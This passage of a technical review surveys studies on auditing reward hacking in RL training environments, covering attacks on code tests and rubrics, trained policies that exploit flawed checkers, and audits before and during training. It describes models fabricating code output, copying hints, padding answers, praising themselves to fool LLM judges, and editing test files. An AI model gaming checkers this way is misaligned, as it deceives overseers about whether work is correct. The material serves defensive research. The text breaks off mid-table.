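A builder with thousands of tasks may prefer to find the weak ones with little effort and repair or drop them before training. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested this on programming tasks from real projects. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote incorrect code changes intended to pass each project's tests. On the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, it could use the results of failed attempts to improve its attacks over three rounds, while on R2E-Gym it had one attempt per task.

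| Benchmark | Tasks that accepted an attack | Model cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 14 of 49 | $6.04 |
| R2E-Gym | 4 of 16 | $8.29 |

The first round exposed nine of the 14 SWE-bench tasks. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for the SWE-bench rate is about 18% to 42%.

Rajan ran every change in a copy of the project, which proves that the tests accepted it. The evidence that the change was wrong is weaker. The model was told to write incorrect code, but the definition of a successful attack does not include a separate test of whether it did.

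The screening tool also combines several measures into one score and recommends keeping, fixing or dropping each task. It recommended keeping 38 of 50 tasks and fixing or dropping the other 12. Since 14 of the 50 were exploitable, the 38 included at least two exploitable tasks. A builder who cares mainly about false positives should look at the successful attacks directly rather than at a combined score.

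To see whether these weaknesses matter in practice, Rajan compared the results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Models scored about 14 percentage points higher on the exploitable tasks than on other tasks with the same human-rated difficulty. This fits the idea that models benefit from weak tests, but the confidence interval of 12 to 16 points is too narrow. All 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, so a few exploitable tasks that happen to be easy would raise every model's score.

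The repairs needed more checking than the attacks. A language model wrote new tests for 11 weak tasks, and an LLM judge concluded that the tests had fixed ten of them. Rajan then ran each new test on its task's correct solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the correct solution. Some tests couldn't run properly, and others required the opposite of what the program was supposed to do. Discarding the bad tests left only three tasks repaired, but letting the model try again brought the total to nine.

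The same precaution is easy to apply to rubrics. Before adding a model-written criterion, a builder can check whether the reference deliverable meets it. This would catch criteria that are plainly wrong, but not those that reject good answers that differ from the reference.

### Attacks on rubrics

In most of these audits, the checkers are programs. The closest evidence for memos comes from *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks require a firm conclusion that the supplied documents can't support, as when a client wants an exact valuation but hasn't provided the accounts. An honest answer has to explain what is missing.

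Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such tasks. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer intended to score highly, and another model graded it alongside an honest answer. An attack succeeded if its answer scored at least as high as the honest one and violated a prepared list of which claims the documents did and didn't permit. Attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model had written them.

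In one task, the documents contained no trials of whether a drug prevented an infection. The rubric equated this lack of trials with a zero probability of prevention. The attacker answered "0.0%" and got 100 points, while an honest answer got 36. A more careful judge would not have prevented this, because the error was in the rubric.

The success rate of attacks depends heavily on which reviewer judges whether an answer is wrong. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only the model setup that applied the list of permitted claims. Attacks succeeded 33% of the time with one setup, 76% with another and 67% with a third. A buyer comparing two suppliers' audits should therefore have the same reviewer confirm both sets of attacks.

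Other systems prompt the attacker to produce work that looks respectable. *Rubricon* (2026) instructs a model to meet every criterion while making the answer as poor as possible in ways the rubric doesn't test. In *PReMISE* (2026), a separate model judges whether each high-scoring answer deserves its score or exploits the rubric. This check matters because an attacker may produce good work by accident.

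*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines such attacks with repair. An attack counts only if the answer meets every criterion and a quality judge confirms a serious defect. The system then revises the rubric and keeps the revision if the answer loses its full score and a reviewer approves. On nine sets of paired answers, the average share of pairs that the rubrics ranked correctly rose from 70.1% to 77.1%, with ties counting as half.

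When the attacker only described possible defects, without writing an answer that contained them, the average was 71.7%. On one set of difficult conversations, the rubrics revised this way did worse than the originals (69.1% compared with 74.7%), perhaps because they penalized good answers for imagined faults. An auditor should therefore require a complete bad deliverable before changing a rubric.

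None of these tests used a full deal model or legal file, but the general method should work for those too. A model reads the rubric and writes a bad deliverable that passes, and someone confirms that it is bad. The search can start with known weak points, such as the formatting criteria that all four checkers in Dücker and colleagues' banking test often misjudged. Isolating the checker and testing every repair on good work should also transfer. The success rates and costs won't, because running a program can show that it fails, but an expert may need an hour to confirm that a convincing memo is wrong.

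### What a search finds and what it misses

A search can find holes that the builder didn't foresee, and unlike planting errors, it doesn't require correct work to start from. In KernelBench, where the reward depends on how much faster a program runs than a reference program, an attacker that could read the code slowed down the reference program. None of 49 attempts without access to the code did this.

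However, searching for higher reward does not steer an attacker toward damage that leaves the score unchanged, such as the duplicate payment request that Abrich planted. An attacker told to avoid doing the task is even less likely to find such damage, because it occurs in work that is otherwise correct. Planted errors are better for these cases. A builder could also change the attacker's goal, for example by asking it to complete the task, keep full reward and leave one unrequested change in the client's files.

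### When a search finds nothing

A failed search shows only that one attacker didn't find a hole with the access and number of tries it had. Even three failures in a row are weak evidence, because an attacker that succeeds 63% of the time still fails three times in a row about 5% of the time. Of the 295 tasks that Claude Opus 5 had exploited in Zeng and colleagues' study, 201 withstood three new attacks each after repair. This is real progress across the set, but it doesn't show that any particular task is safe.

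A checker that withstands one attacker may fail immediately against a stronger one. In one of Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the attacker in the loop couldn't see the checker's code and gave up after two rounds, so the loop classified the KernelBench checker as robust. Claude Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61% of its attacks, the same rate as before any repairs.

Whether an attacker can see a checker's code matters as much as how capable the attacker is. After Zeng and colleagues repaired the checkers for 53 KernelBench tasks, Claude Opus 5 never obtained undeserved reward without seeing their code, but it did so in 81% of attempts when it could see the code. The repaired checkers still had holes, which the model had missed when it couldn't see the code.

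Like the blind attacker, a policy in training normally can't read the checker. But it makes thousands of attempts in every round, so it can stumble on rare holes that three attacks would almost certainly miss.

An audit report should state which model attacked the checker, what it could see, how many tries it had and who confirmed the results. A failed search is more informative if the attacker had the rubric and the checker's code, because this access partly makes up for having fewer attempts than the policy. The builder should repeat the search when a stronger model becomes available and, during training, with the latest version of the policy.

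## Training experiments with flawed checkers

Finding a flaw in a checker doesn't show how much harm the flaw will do in training. Several groups have measured this harm by training models with checkers whose errors they knew or could estimate. They found that the kind of error often matters more than the error rate.

### When errors are random

In the simplest case, a checker makes mistakes at random, so every wrong attempt has the same chance of passing, whatever it contains. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO teaches a policy under such a checker. Let *t* be the share of correct attempts that pass, *f* the share of wrong attempts that pass, and *p* the share of all attempts that are wrong. The mean reward is

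$$q = (1-p)\,t + p f$$

and its standard deviation is σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)). On average, a correct attempt gets an advantage of (*t* − *q*)/σ and a wrong one gets (*f* − *q*)/σ. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\frac{t-f}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

The difference *J* = *t* − *f* is known as Youden's index. As long as it is positive, correct attempts get the higher advantage on average. The share of wrong attempts then changes at the rate

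$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. If *J* is positive, the wrong share shrinks towards zero. If *J* is zero, training has no direction, and if *J* is negative, wrong attempts take over. Random errors therefore slow learning without changing where it ends, provided *J* stays positive and the policy sometimes gets the task right. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python tasks with randomly corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose when *J* was above zero and fell when it was below.

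In the earlier calculation for a task with a 2% success rate, 88% of rewards were undeserved with Gemini 3 Flash inside Gandalf. The share of correct attempts would still grow if the errors were random, because a correct attempt had a 93% chance of a reward and a wrong one only 14%. Learning would be slow, since the gap in advantage between correct and wrong attempts would be 31% of what a perfect checker gives. With GPT-6.1-Sol it would be 56%, although *J* is about 0.8 for both models, so *J* indicates the direction of learning but is a poor guide to its speed.

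### One wrong answer that always passes

This invented example compares random checker errors with non-random ones. A policy's attempts at a task are correct answers, ordinary wrong answers, or wrong answers that contain a certain stock phrase. Two checkers each accept 90% of correct answers and 1.25% of wrong ones. The first spreads its false positives evenly over all wrong answers, while the second accepts every wrong answer with the phrase and no other wrong answers.

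| Answer | Share of attempts | Average advantage, random errors | Average advantage, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | +1.81 | +1.81 |
| Ordinary wrong | 79% | −0.45 | −0.48 |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 1% | −0.45 | +2.06 |

An audit that measured only error rates would find no difference between these checkers, and *J* is 0.89 for both. Under the first, the phrase disappears along with the other wrong answers. Under the second, it receives the highest advantage. Once the ordinary wrong answers have disappeared, every remaining wrong answer contains the phrase, so the false positive rate is 100% and *J* has fallen to −0.1. The condition *J* > 0 held at the time of the audit, but training caused it to fail.

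If the second checker also accepted all correct answers, the phrase would earn the same reward as correct work, so the reward would not train the policy to stop using it. In Rad and colleagues' model, the most common of several equally rewarded answers eventually replaces the rest. A policy that rarely succeeds at a task may therefore learn to give the phrase instead of a correct answer.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

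Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with real models. They chose sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer, and deliberately introduced one kind of error at a time into the checker. The table gives the percentage of new sums that two models answered correctly on one try after training. Before training, OLMo3-7B got 16% right and Qwen3-1.7B got 21%.

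| Error planted in the checker | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 85.6 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 93.0 | 85.2 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 54.3 | 69.2 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 54.3 | 64.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 2.0 | 0.6 |

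Egashira and colleagues describe the first three errors as causing delay, because the model learns more slowly but reaches a similar level. That description understates the harm to OLMo, which finished 13 points lower than with a perfect checker when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. A builder with a fixed training budget would count that gap as a loss.

The 10% tolerance and the word "Certainly" caused a *plateau*. With the tolerance, nearly every attempt passed after about 50 steps, which left the model almost nothing to learn from. Financial checkers that accept a range could have the same problem. When the researchers kept only the upper or lower half of an accepted range, fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but the models ended up worse, apparently because the reward pushed their answers in one direction.

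Rewarding a model for the word "python" caused a collapse. Neither "python" nor "Certainly" is wrong in itself, but each word came with different behavior. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of its answer and then mostly solved the sum properly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote code, didn't run it, and made up the output.

The researchers calculated a *conditional advantage* to predict which habits do damage. They scored the untrained model's attempts with the perfect checker, then averaged the resulting advantages over those containing a given phrase. A positive value means the phrase tends to accompany correct work. They then trained about 60 copies of OLMo, each with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these copies show the pattern.

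| Phrase that always passes | Attempts containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

When a flawed checker rewards a phrase that accompanies correct work, the phrase and the correct work spread together, and training plateaus. Training collapses if the rewarded phrase is common and accompanies wrong work. For example, the model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Rarer phrases that accompany wrong work tend to fade before the model learns to use them.

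A third model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the flaw that ruined the other two had no effect on it. The harm a flaw does may therefore depend on the model being trained. It also depends on how consistently the checker makes the mistake. When the checker wrongly accepted "python" only half the time, the models no longer exploited the flaw and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

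False negatives usually did less harm, but they can also teach odd behaviour. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that misled the language detector.

### Rising reward with falling correctness

The "python" checker rewarded a habit that made answers worse, but correctness can also collapse when correct and wrong work earn the same reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), a small model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The checker read only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Every prompt included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed.

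Over 20 rounds of training, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same happened in all five repetitions. The setup made this outcome more likely, because the researchers had first shown the model examples of copying, and 39% of its answers were already wrong but accepted when reinforcement learning began.

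Moya and colleagues derive when the accepted errors gain on the correct answers. Let *s* with a subscript be the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make a group of answers more likely, for correct answers (*G*), accepted errors (*H*) and rejected answers (*N*), and let *h* be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share grows if

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

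The first term is positive if learning to avoid rejected answers also moves the model towards the shortcut. For example, learning to write the last pair correctly may make copying the hint more likely. The second term is never negative, and it grows with *h*, so a shortcut that is already common tends to spread faster. In a simpler simulation, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when 50% were wrong.

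A builder watching this run would have seen only a rising reward. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can reliably detect the problem from the training record alone, even if the record contains every prompt, answer and score. The proof compares two situations, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The correct labels never enter training, so both produce the same record. Someone who knows the subject can still spot the bad answers by reading them, but they are using information that the checker doesn't have.

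### A weak judge and a strong judge

The checkers described so far grade short answers. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI studied the kind of checker that matters for memos, an LLM judge that applies a weighted rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions. In each field, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

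A panel of three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but their marks did not affect the training. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed with it on 92% in both fields.

To measure what training was teaching, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart. For criterion *k* with weight *w*ₖ, let *N*ₖ be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and let *U*ₖ be 1 if all three panel models reject it. Then

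$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k U_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

For example, suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects the last two. The exploitation rate is (3 + 2)/10, or 50%.

| Field and training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
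| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the whole panel rejected most of the newly credited criteria. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in medicine.

Some of that rise may not be exploitation. A judge that sometimes changes its verdict at random will newly credit a few unmet criteria at every checkpoint. When real improvement slows, these errors make up a larger share of the new credits, even without any exploitation. But results on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors, also suggest exploitation. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.6%.

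The strong judge's remaining exploitation is harder to interpret because the panel may be wrong about some of the disputed credits. In a separate comparison, that judge agreed with human experts about as well as the panel's members did.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those same answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. Under the weak judge, it peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the best panel score, while the training reward kept rising until at or near the end. Because the method treats the rubric as the standard, it can't reveal a requirement that the rubric omits.

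### How the judges gave undeserved credit

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the panel unanimously rejected it, and used language models to sort them by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound requirement. In 34.6%, it treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it, and in the remaining 29.4%, it matched the criterion too loosely.

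The criteria and faulty work in this table are invented illustrations from law and finance. The percentages come from medicine and science.

| Cause | Share | Illustrative criterion | Work that the judge wrongly credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound: one element missing | 32.9% | States the notice period and the fee for leaving the lease early | Gives only the notice period |
| Part of a compound: list too short | 3.1% | Lists all four conditions for completing the acquisition | Lists three |
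| Unstated: claim inferred | 17.9% | States that the landlord's consent is not required | Says the tenant may leave, and never mentions consent |
| Unstated: support missing | 16.6% | Recommends the median multiple and explains why | Recommends it without a reason |
| Too loose: related concept | 8.3% | Gives the net profit margin | Gives the operating margin |
| Too loose: topic only | 21.1% | States that liability is capped at 12 months' fees | Discusses liability caps in general |

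The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was almost the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. If the mix is similar in law and finance, an auditor can plant these six kinds of defect in correct work before training and expect them to stay relevant as the policy changes. The most common kind is easy to prevent by splitting a criterion with two requirements into two criteria.

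### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A perfect judge would still reward bad work if the rubric left something out. To separate this problem from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the original model with answers from the model trained in medicine with the strong judge. The three panel models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

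| Quality, scored from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. Adding material was the easiest way to earn more reward, and little in the rubrics discouraged it. In a sample of 500 questions, criteria that required something to be present made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and criteria that penalized errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

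The researchers told judges working without a rubric to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which may exaggerate the decline. On HealthBench questions, where criteria against unwanted content carry more weight, the overall score fell by only 0.24 points. The researchers also ran each configuration only once. Still, the better judge didn't solve the problem, although it roughly halved the loss of quality compared with the weak one.

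Professional rubrics that list only what an answer must contain, as those in APEX-Agents do, probably have the same weakness. An auditor can test for it before training by adding two pages of irrelevant background and one plausible false statement to a correct memo. If the reward doesn't fall, the builder needs to add criteria that penalize padding and errors, and replacing the judge won't help.

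### Planted biases and how soon a policy finds them

In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, many flaws acted at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test system called CHERRL that adds one known bias to an LLM judge. The reward is

$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,b$$

where *b* is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise, and α, usually 0.5, is the size of the bonus. The features were certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. Because CHERRL records the clean score separately, the researchers could tell when the policy began to pursue the bonus instead of quality.

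Qwen3-4B was trained with each bias on two datasets, one on following instructions and one on health questions, and it exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the feature accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and a ratio below 1 means that it accompanied bad ones. The last column compares each model with one trained on the clean reward, using a separate benchmark in the same field.

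| Dataset and bias | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began | Change in benchmark score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, blessings | 1.02 | 68 | −4.2 |
| Health, certain words | 0.91 | 91 | −3.0 |
| Instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 | −6.0 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 | −6.0 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | −11.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | −9.6 |

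The policy found a bias sooner when the feature the checker favored already accompanied good work, which fits Egashira and colleagues' results with phrases. But self-praise, which took longest to appear, did the most damage. A short trial run would have missed it, so a builder can't dismiss a bias because the policy hasn't exploited it in the first few hundred steps. Two runs showed no exploitation, and the researchers suspect that the features were too rare for the policy to discover in the time available.

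The researchers also used CHERRL to test whether an AI agent could identify when exploitation began in the six affected runs. The agent read the answers and total scores without knowing which bias had been planted. The best version was off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately detected nothing in three of the runs. The agent compared early answers with late ones, which a builder can do by hand with a few samples from each checkpoint.

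### Flaws that nobody planted

Planted errors may be easier to exploit than natural ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on programming tasks whose ordinary tests were too weak. Wrong programs that passed the tests didn't become more common in any family, and they seemed to become slightly less common in one. The theory of random errors predicts this, because the tests still separated right programs from wrong ones on average.

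*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) similarly found that training with stricter tests, written for 143 of 512 tasks, barely changed the policy. On those tasks, the new tests rejected about 19% of the changes that the old tests had accepted, and that share stayed about the same throughout training. In two runs, policies trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often, averaged over training, than policies trained with the old ones. However, the new tests caught only a quarter of the known false positives in a sample, so the experiment compared a flawed checker with a somewhat less flawed one. By contrast, the paper cites Arctic-SWE, a project that reported better results after strengthening the tests for 4,889 tasks.

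These results may differ from those from planted flaws because some exploits work on many more tasks than others. A loose test for one program accepts a mistake peculiar to that program, which doesn't help on the next task, but a phrase that misleads an LLM judge can earn reward on every task the judge marks. If this explanation is right, office environments are more vulnerable than these coding experiments suggest, because one judge often marks thousands of memos.

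Audits also find problems other than false positives. The same coding study reports that a set of audited tasks trained better policies than an unaudited set of equal size and difficulty, on two separate benchmarks. Selecting tasks by how often the model passed them gave no such gain. This is the most direct evidence here that auditing before training improves results, though it concerns code, and the benefit seems to come largely from repairs other than stricter tests.

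Defects in the environment can matter as much as those in the checker. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) started with verified web environments, put defects back one type at a time, and trained the same small policy on each version. The most common defects weren't the most harmful. A visible but superficial defect may do no harm, while a rare one that makes a task impossible means the policy can't earn the reward honestly. A builder with limited time should therefore rank defects by their likely effect on the reward rather than by frequency.

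### Auditing before training or during it

A builder can also keep a flawed checker and use a better one on some of the attempts during training. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker every tenth step largely eliminated the plateaus, but they had to use it every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python".

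Moya and colleagues audited individual answers and adjusted the training update to make the errors they found less likely. When they audited every accepted answer, the policy in the digit task ended up 97.2% correct. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers, which took 72 audits per run, it ended up 95.2% correct, compared with 2.2% without audits.

Choosing which attempts to audit can further reduce the auditing needed. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programming tasks that a model could pass by supplying its own fake test function. A hack gets the largest advantage when few other attempts at the task pass. Among 16 attempts, a hack's advantage is +3.87 if it is the only attempt to pass and +0.58 if it is one of 12. Li and colleagues therefore audited the tasks with the fewest passing attempts first, checking every pass on each selected task.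 They started with a policy already hacking in about 24% of its attempts and trained it for 40 more steps.

| Passing attempts audited | Order | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% |
| One third | Random attempts | 46–56% |
| One third | Random tasks | 36–52% |
| One third | Tasks with fewest passes first | near 0% |
| One fifth | Tasks with fewest passes first | 0.1–0.3% |
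| One tenth | Tasks with fewest passes first | 40–45% |

The reward for a hack that the audit catches also matters. A passing program earned 3.5 points and an ordinary failure 0.5. If a task's only passes are hacks and each drops to 0.5 when caught, all the scores become equal and the policy learns nothing from them. Li and colleagues instead gave a caught hack −2.5, as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it, which exactly reverses the advantages. In runs that audited the eight tasks with the fewest passes at each step, the penalty cut late hacking from 46% to 0.04%.

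The strong check in these experiments was a full set of tests, which is cheap to run and reliable, but memos have no equivalent. If each round has 2,048 attempts, 10% pass, and an expert reviews a fifth of those for 30 minutes each, the expert does about 41 reviews in 20 hours per round, or more than 800 hours of work over 40 rounds. A better LLM judge that can open the files would cost much less, but the policy could then learn to exploit whatever both judges miss.

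Li and colleagues didn't compare their method with repairing the checker before training. Auditing first seems the better use of an expert's time, because one repaired criterion improves the reward for every later attempt at that task, and many of the damaging flaws described here are simple enough to test for in advance. But audits during training can catch habits that no auditor anticipated and that may take hundreds of steps to appear. Even a few expert reviews per round, focused on tasks where only one or two attempts passed, would give the builder examples to add to the checker's tests before the next run.

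## Reports from environment builders and training runs

People who build environments for a living encounter accidental flaws in checkers, unlike researchers who plant flaws to study them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people, nine through calls and nine in writing. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a checker resist reward hacking. Reward hacking was still a top priority, although models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

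Interviewees also worried about quality control. One lab researcher asked how a builder can be sure that contractors aren't using language models to write the tasks. Another researcher complained about buggy, AI-written copies of websites.

The interviewees are anonymous, and many of them sell environments. Their answers are good evidence of what the industry worries about, but they include no figures on how often checkers fail.

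### What an audit can cost

Several interviewees said a task costs $200 to $2,000, and that rare software tasks cost as much as $20,000. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. If this is roughly right, training on a task usually costs more than buying it. The real figure must vary with the model and the number of attempts, and Mechanize has an interest in a high estimate because it makes expensive tasks look like good value.

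The following invented budget for one task uses the cost of grading a banking deliverable with Gandalf, the highest average cost in Zeng and colleagues' study of attack and repair, and an assumed expert rate.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Grade 50 altered deliverables three times each, at $0.41 | $61 |
| Search for exploits and repair the checker | $4 |
| Two hours of an expert's time, at $150 an hour | $300 |
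| **Total** | **$365** |

This is more than the price of a $200 task but only 15% of the estimated computing cost. If wasted computing is the only loss counted, the full audit pays for itself by rescuing about one task in seven. The automated steps alone cost $65 and break even by rescuing one in 37. A sensible plan is therefore to run the automated steps on every task and send the expert a sample, along with any deliverable that the checker seems to have wrongly accepted. The search cost is based on terminal tasks, and attacks on long memos or spreadsheets would probably cost more.

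A tight bound on the error rate of a single task is unaffordable at these prices. In the earlier example, an expert would have to confirm that about 1,350 attempts were wrong, which would cost nearly $17,000 at the same hourly rate.

### Exploits and faults that training teams found

To stop the self-praise that misled Meta's judge, He and colleagues added two criteria to every task. The first requires the response to be free of odd material such as long self-evaluation, and the second requires it to be complete, with no cut-off last sentence. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, and that self-praise and overlong answers appeared when they left the criteria out.

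They give examples as evidence for the repair but no counts, and the same judge applies both the old and new criteria. The habit may have become rare without disappearing.

They also compared two ways of turning criteria into a reward. A model rewarded only for meeting every criterion did so on 58.1% of benchmark tasks, compared with 53.6% for a model rewarded for the fraction of criteria met. They suspect that a fallible judge adds more noise when each criterion counts separately. But the benchmark gives credit only for complete success, which favours the first model, and the second did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation (64.4% against 56.4%).

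*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Huawei for training coding agents. It lists six faults that made rewards unreliable and reports how often four of them occurred before the team added defences.

| Fault | Incidence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the project's history, which can contain the fix | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history while the agent works |
| Agent downloads the official fix | 1.9% | Block the network with a program the agent can't alter |
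| Agent edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo such edits |
| Checker applies the official fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |
| Checker needs network access | not given | Package everything it needs in advance |
| Software is only partly installed | not given | Report a setup failure, not a score of zero |

The last three faults occur whatever the agent does. A financial checker would have the fourth fault if it opened the reference workbook instead of the submitted one. Submitting a blank workbook would reveal this immediately.

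The figures are not rates of undeserved reward, because the table gives no denominators for the first three and an agent that reads the history doesn't necessarily copy from it. They also cover only faults the team noticed, and Du, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their defences may not stop other strategies.

### Sweeps before training

The same team started with 36,884 candidate tasks and used simple rules to reduce them to 22,806. It removed another 1,125, or 4.9%, while building each task and testing its checker. A model then attempted every remaining task four times, and the team kept the 2,699 tasks that the model solved one, two or three times.

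This last filter is meant to find tasks of useful difficulty, but it also removes some bad checkers, because a checker that accepts everything produces four passes and one that rejects everything produces none. But if a checker has a loophole that the model finds only occasionally, the task gets one to three passes and stays in the training set.

In *Train What You Deploy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked 14,601 terminal tasks from TMax, a public collection. Each task has one test for its starting state and another for its final state. The researchers built every environment and ran the starting test. They found that 6.9% of the tasks (about 1,000) were invalid, including 5.9% that failed the starting test. An equivalent office task might ask the agent to correct a spreadsheet that isn't in the folder.

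The sweep didn't run the final test on work known to be right or wrong, so it couldn't reveal false positives. To prevent reward hacking, the researchers add the final test only after the agent has finished. This stops the agent from reading or editing the test, but the policy still learns from the reward what the checker accepts, as happened with Gaia2's early checker. The researchers' claim that an agent can't train against a checker it can't observe is therefore too strong.

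Training results also suggest that a basic sweep isn't enough. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning on 3,500 randomly chosen TMax environments scored lower on average than the paper's own model, which was trained on filtered ones. Some unfiltered environments rewarded bad work because they leaked answers or lacked checks, and others rejected good work because their reference answers were wrong or their tests were too specific. Filtering may also have changed how hard the tasks were, so faulty checkers may not explain the whole gap.

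*LegoEnv* (2026) confirmed that replaying its reference solutions earns the reward and that doing nothing doesn't. These two tests catch a checker that gives every attempt the same verdict, but they can't catch one that accepts nearly correct work. *Veritas* (2026) found this weakness in τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. In 33 of 146 tasks, the checker rejected an attempt that did nothing but accepted a near miss. In another 24, the database comparison accepted an attempt that did nothing.

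The *LegoEnv* team then trained a model on 1,516 environments. The model's pass rate in testing rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% by step 40 and stayed in that range, while the training reward kept rising. The team attributes this to overfitting to the training environments. A model that exploits its checkers can produce the same pattern, as in Moya and colleagues' digit task.

Every request in these environments required at least one change, so nothing rewarded a model for declining. After supervised training on them, two weaker models lost five to eight points on a test of whether they recognise when no available tool suits the request. Legal or financial tasks that always have an answer in the files could similarly teach a model to answer when it should say that a document is missing.

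Reading a small random sample by hand finds other faults. *ProbeAgent* (2026) examined 20 of its environments this way. One had a wrong expected value, and five others had ambiguous format requirements, such as spacing that the checker required but the task never mentioned. The combined fault rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 52%. The paper also replayed reference solutions 225 times in environments with LLM judges, and the reward never varied. This suggests that the judges score clearly correct work consistently, but their verdicts on borderline work may still vary.

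### Correct work marked as failed

Public benchmarks let outsiders check verdicts. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The benchmarks test agents that operate websites and desktop software. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

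| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | Correct work rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
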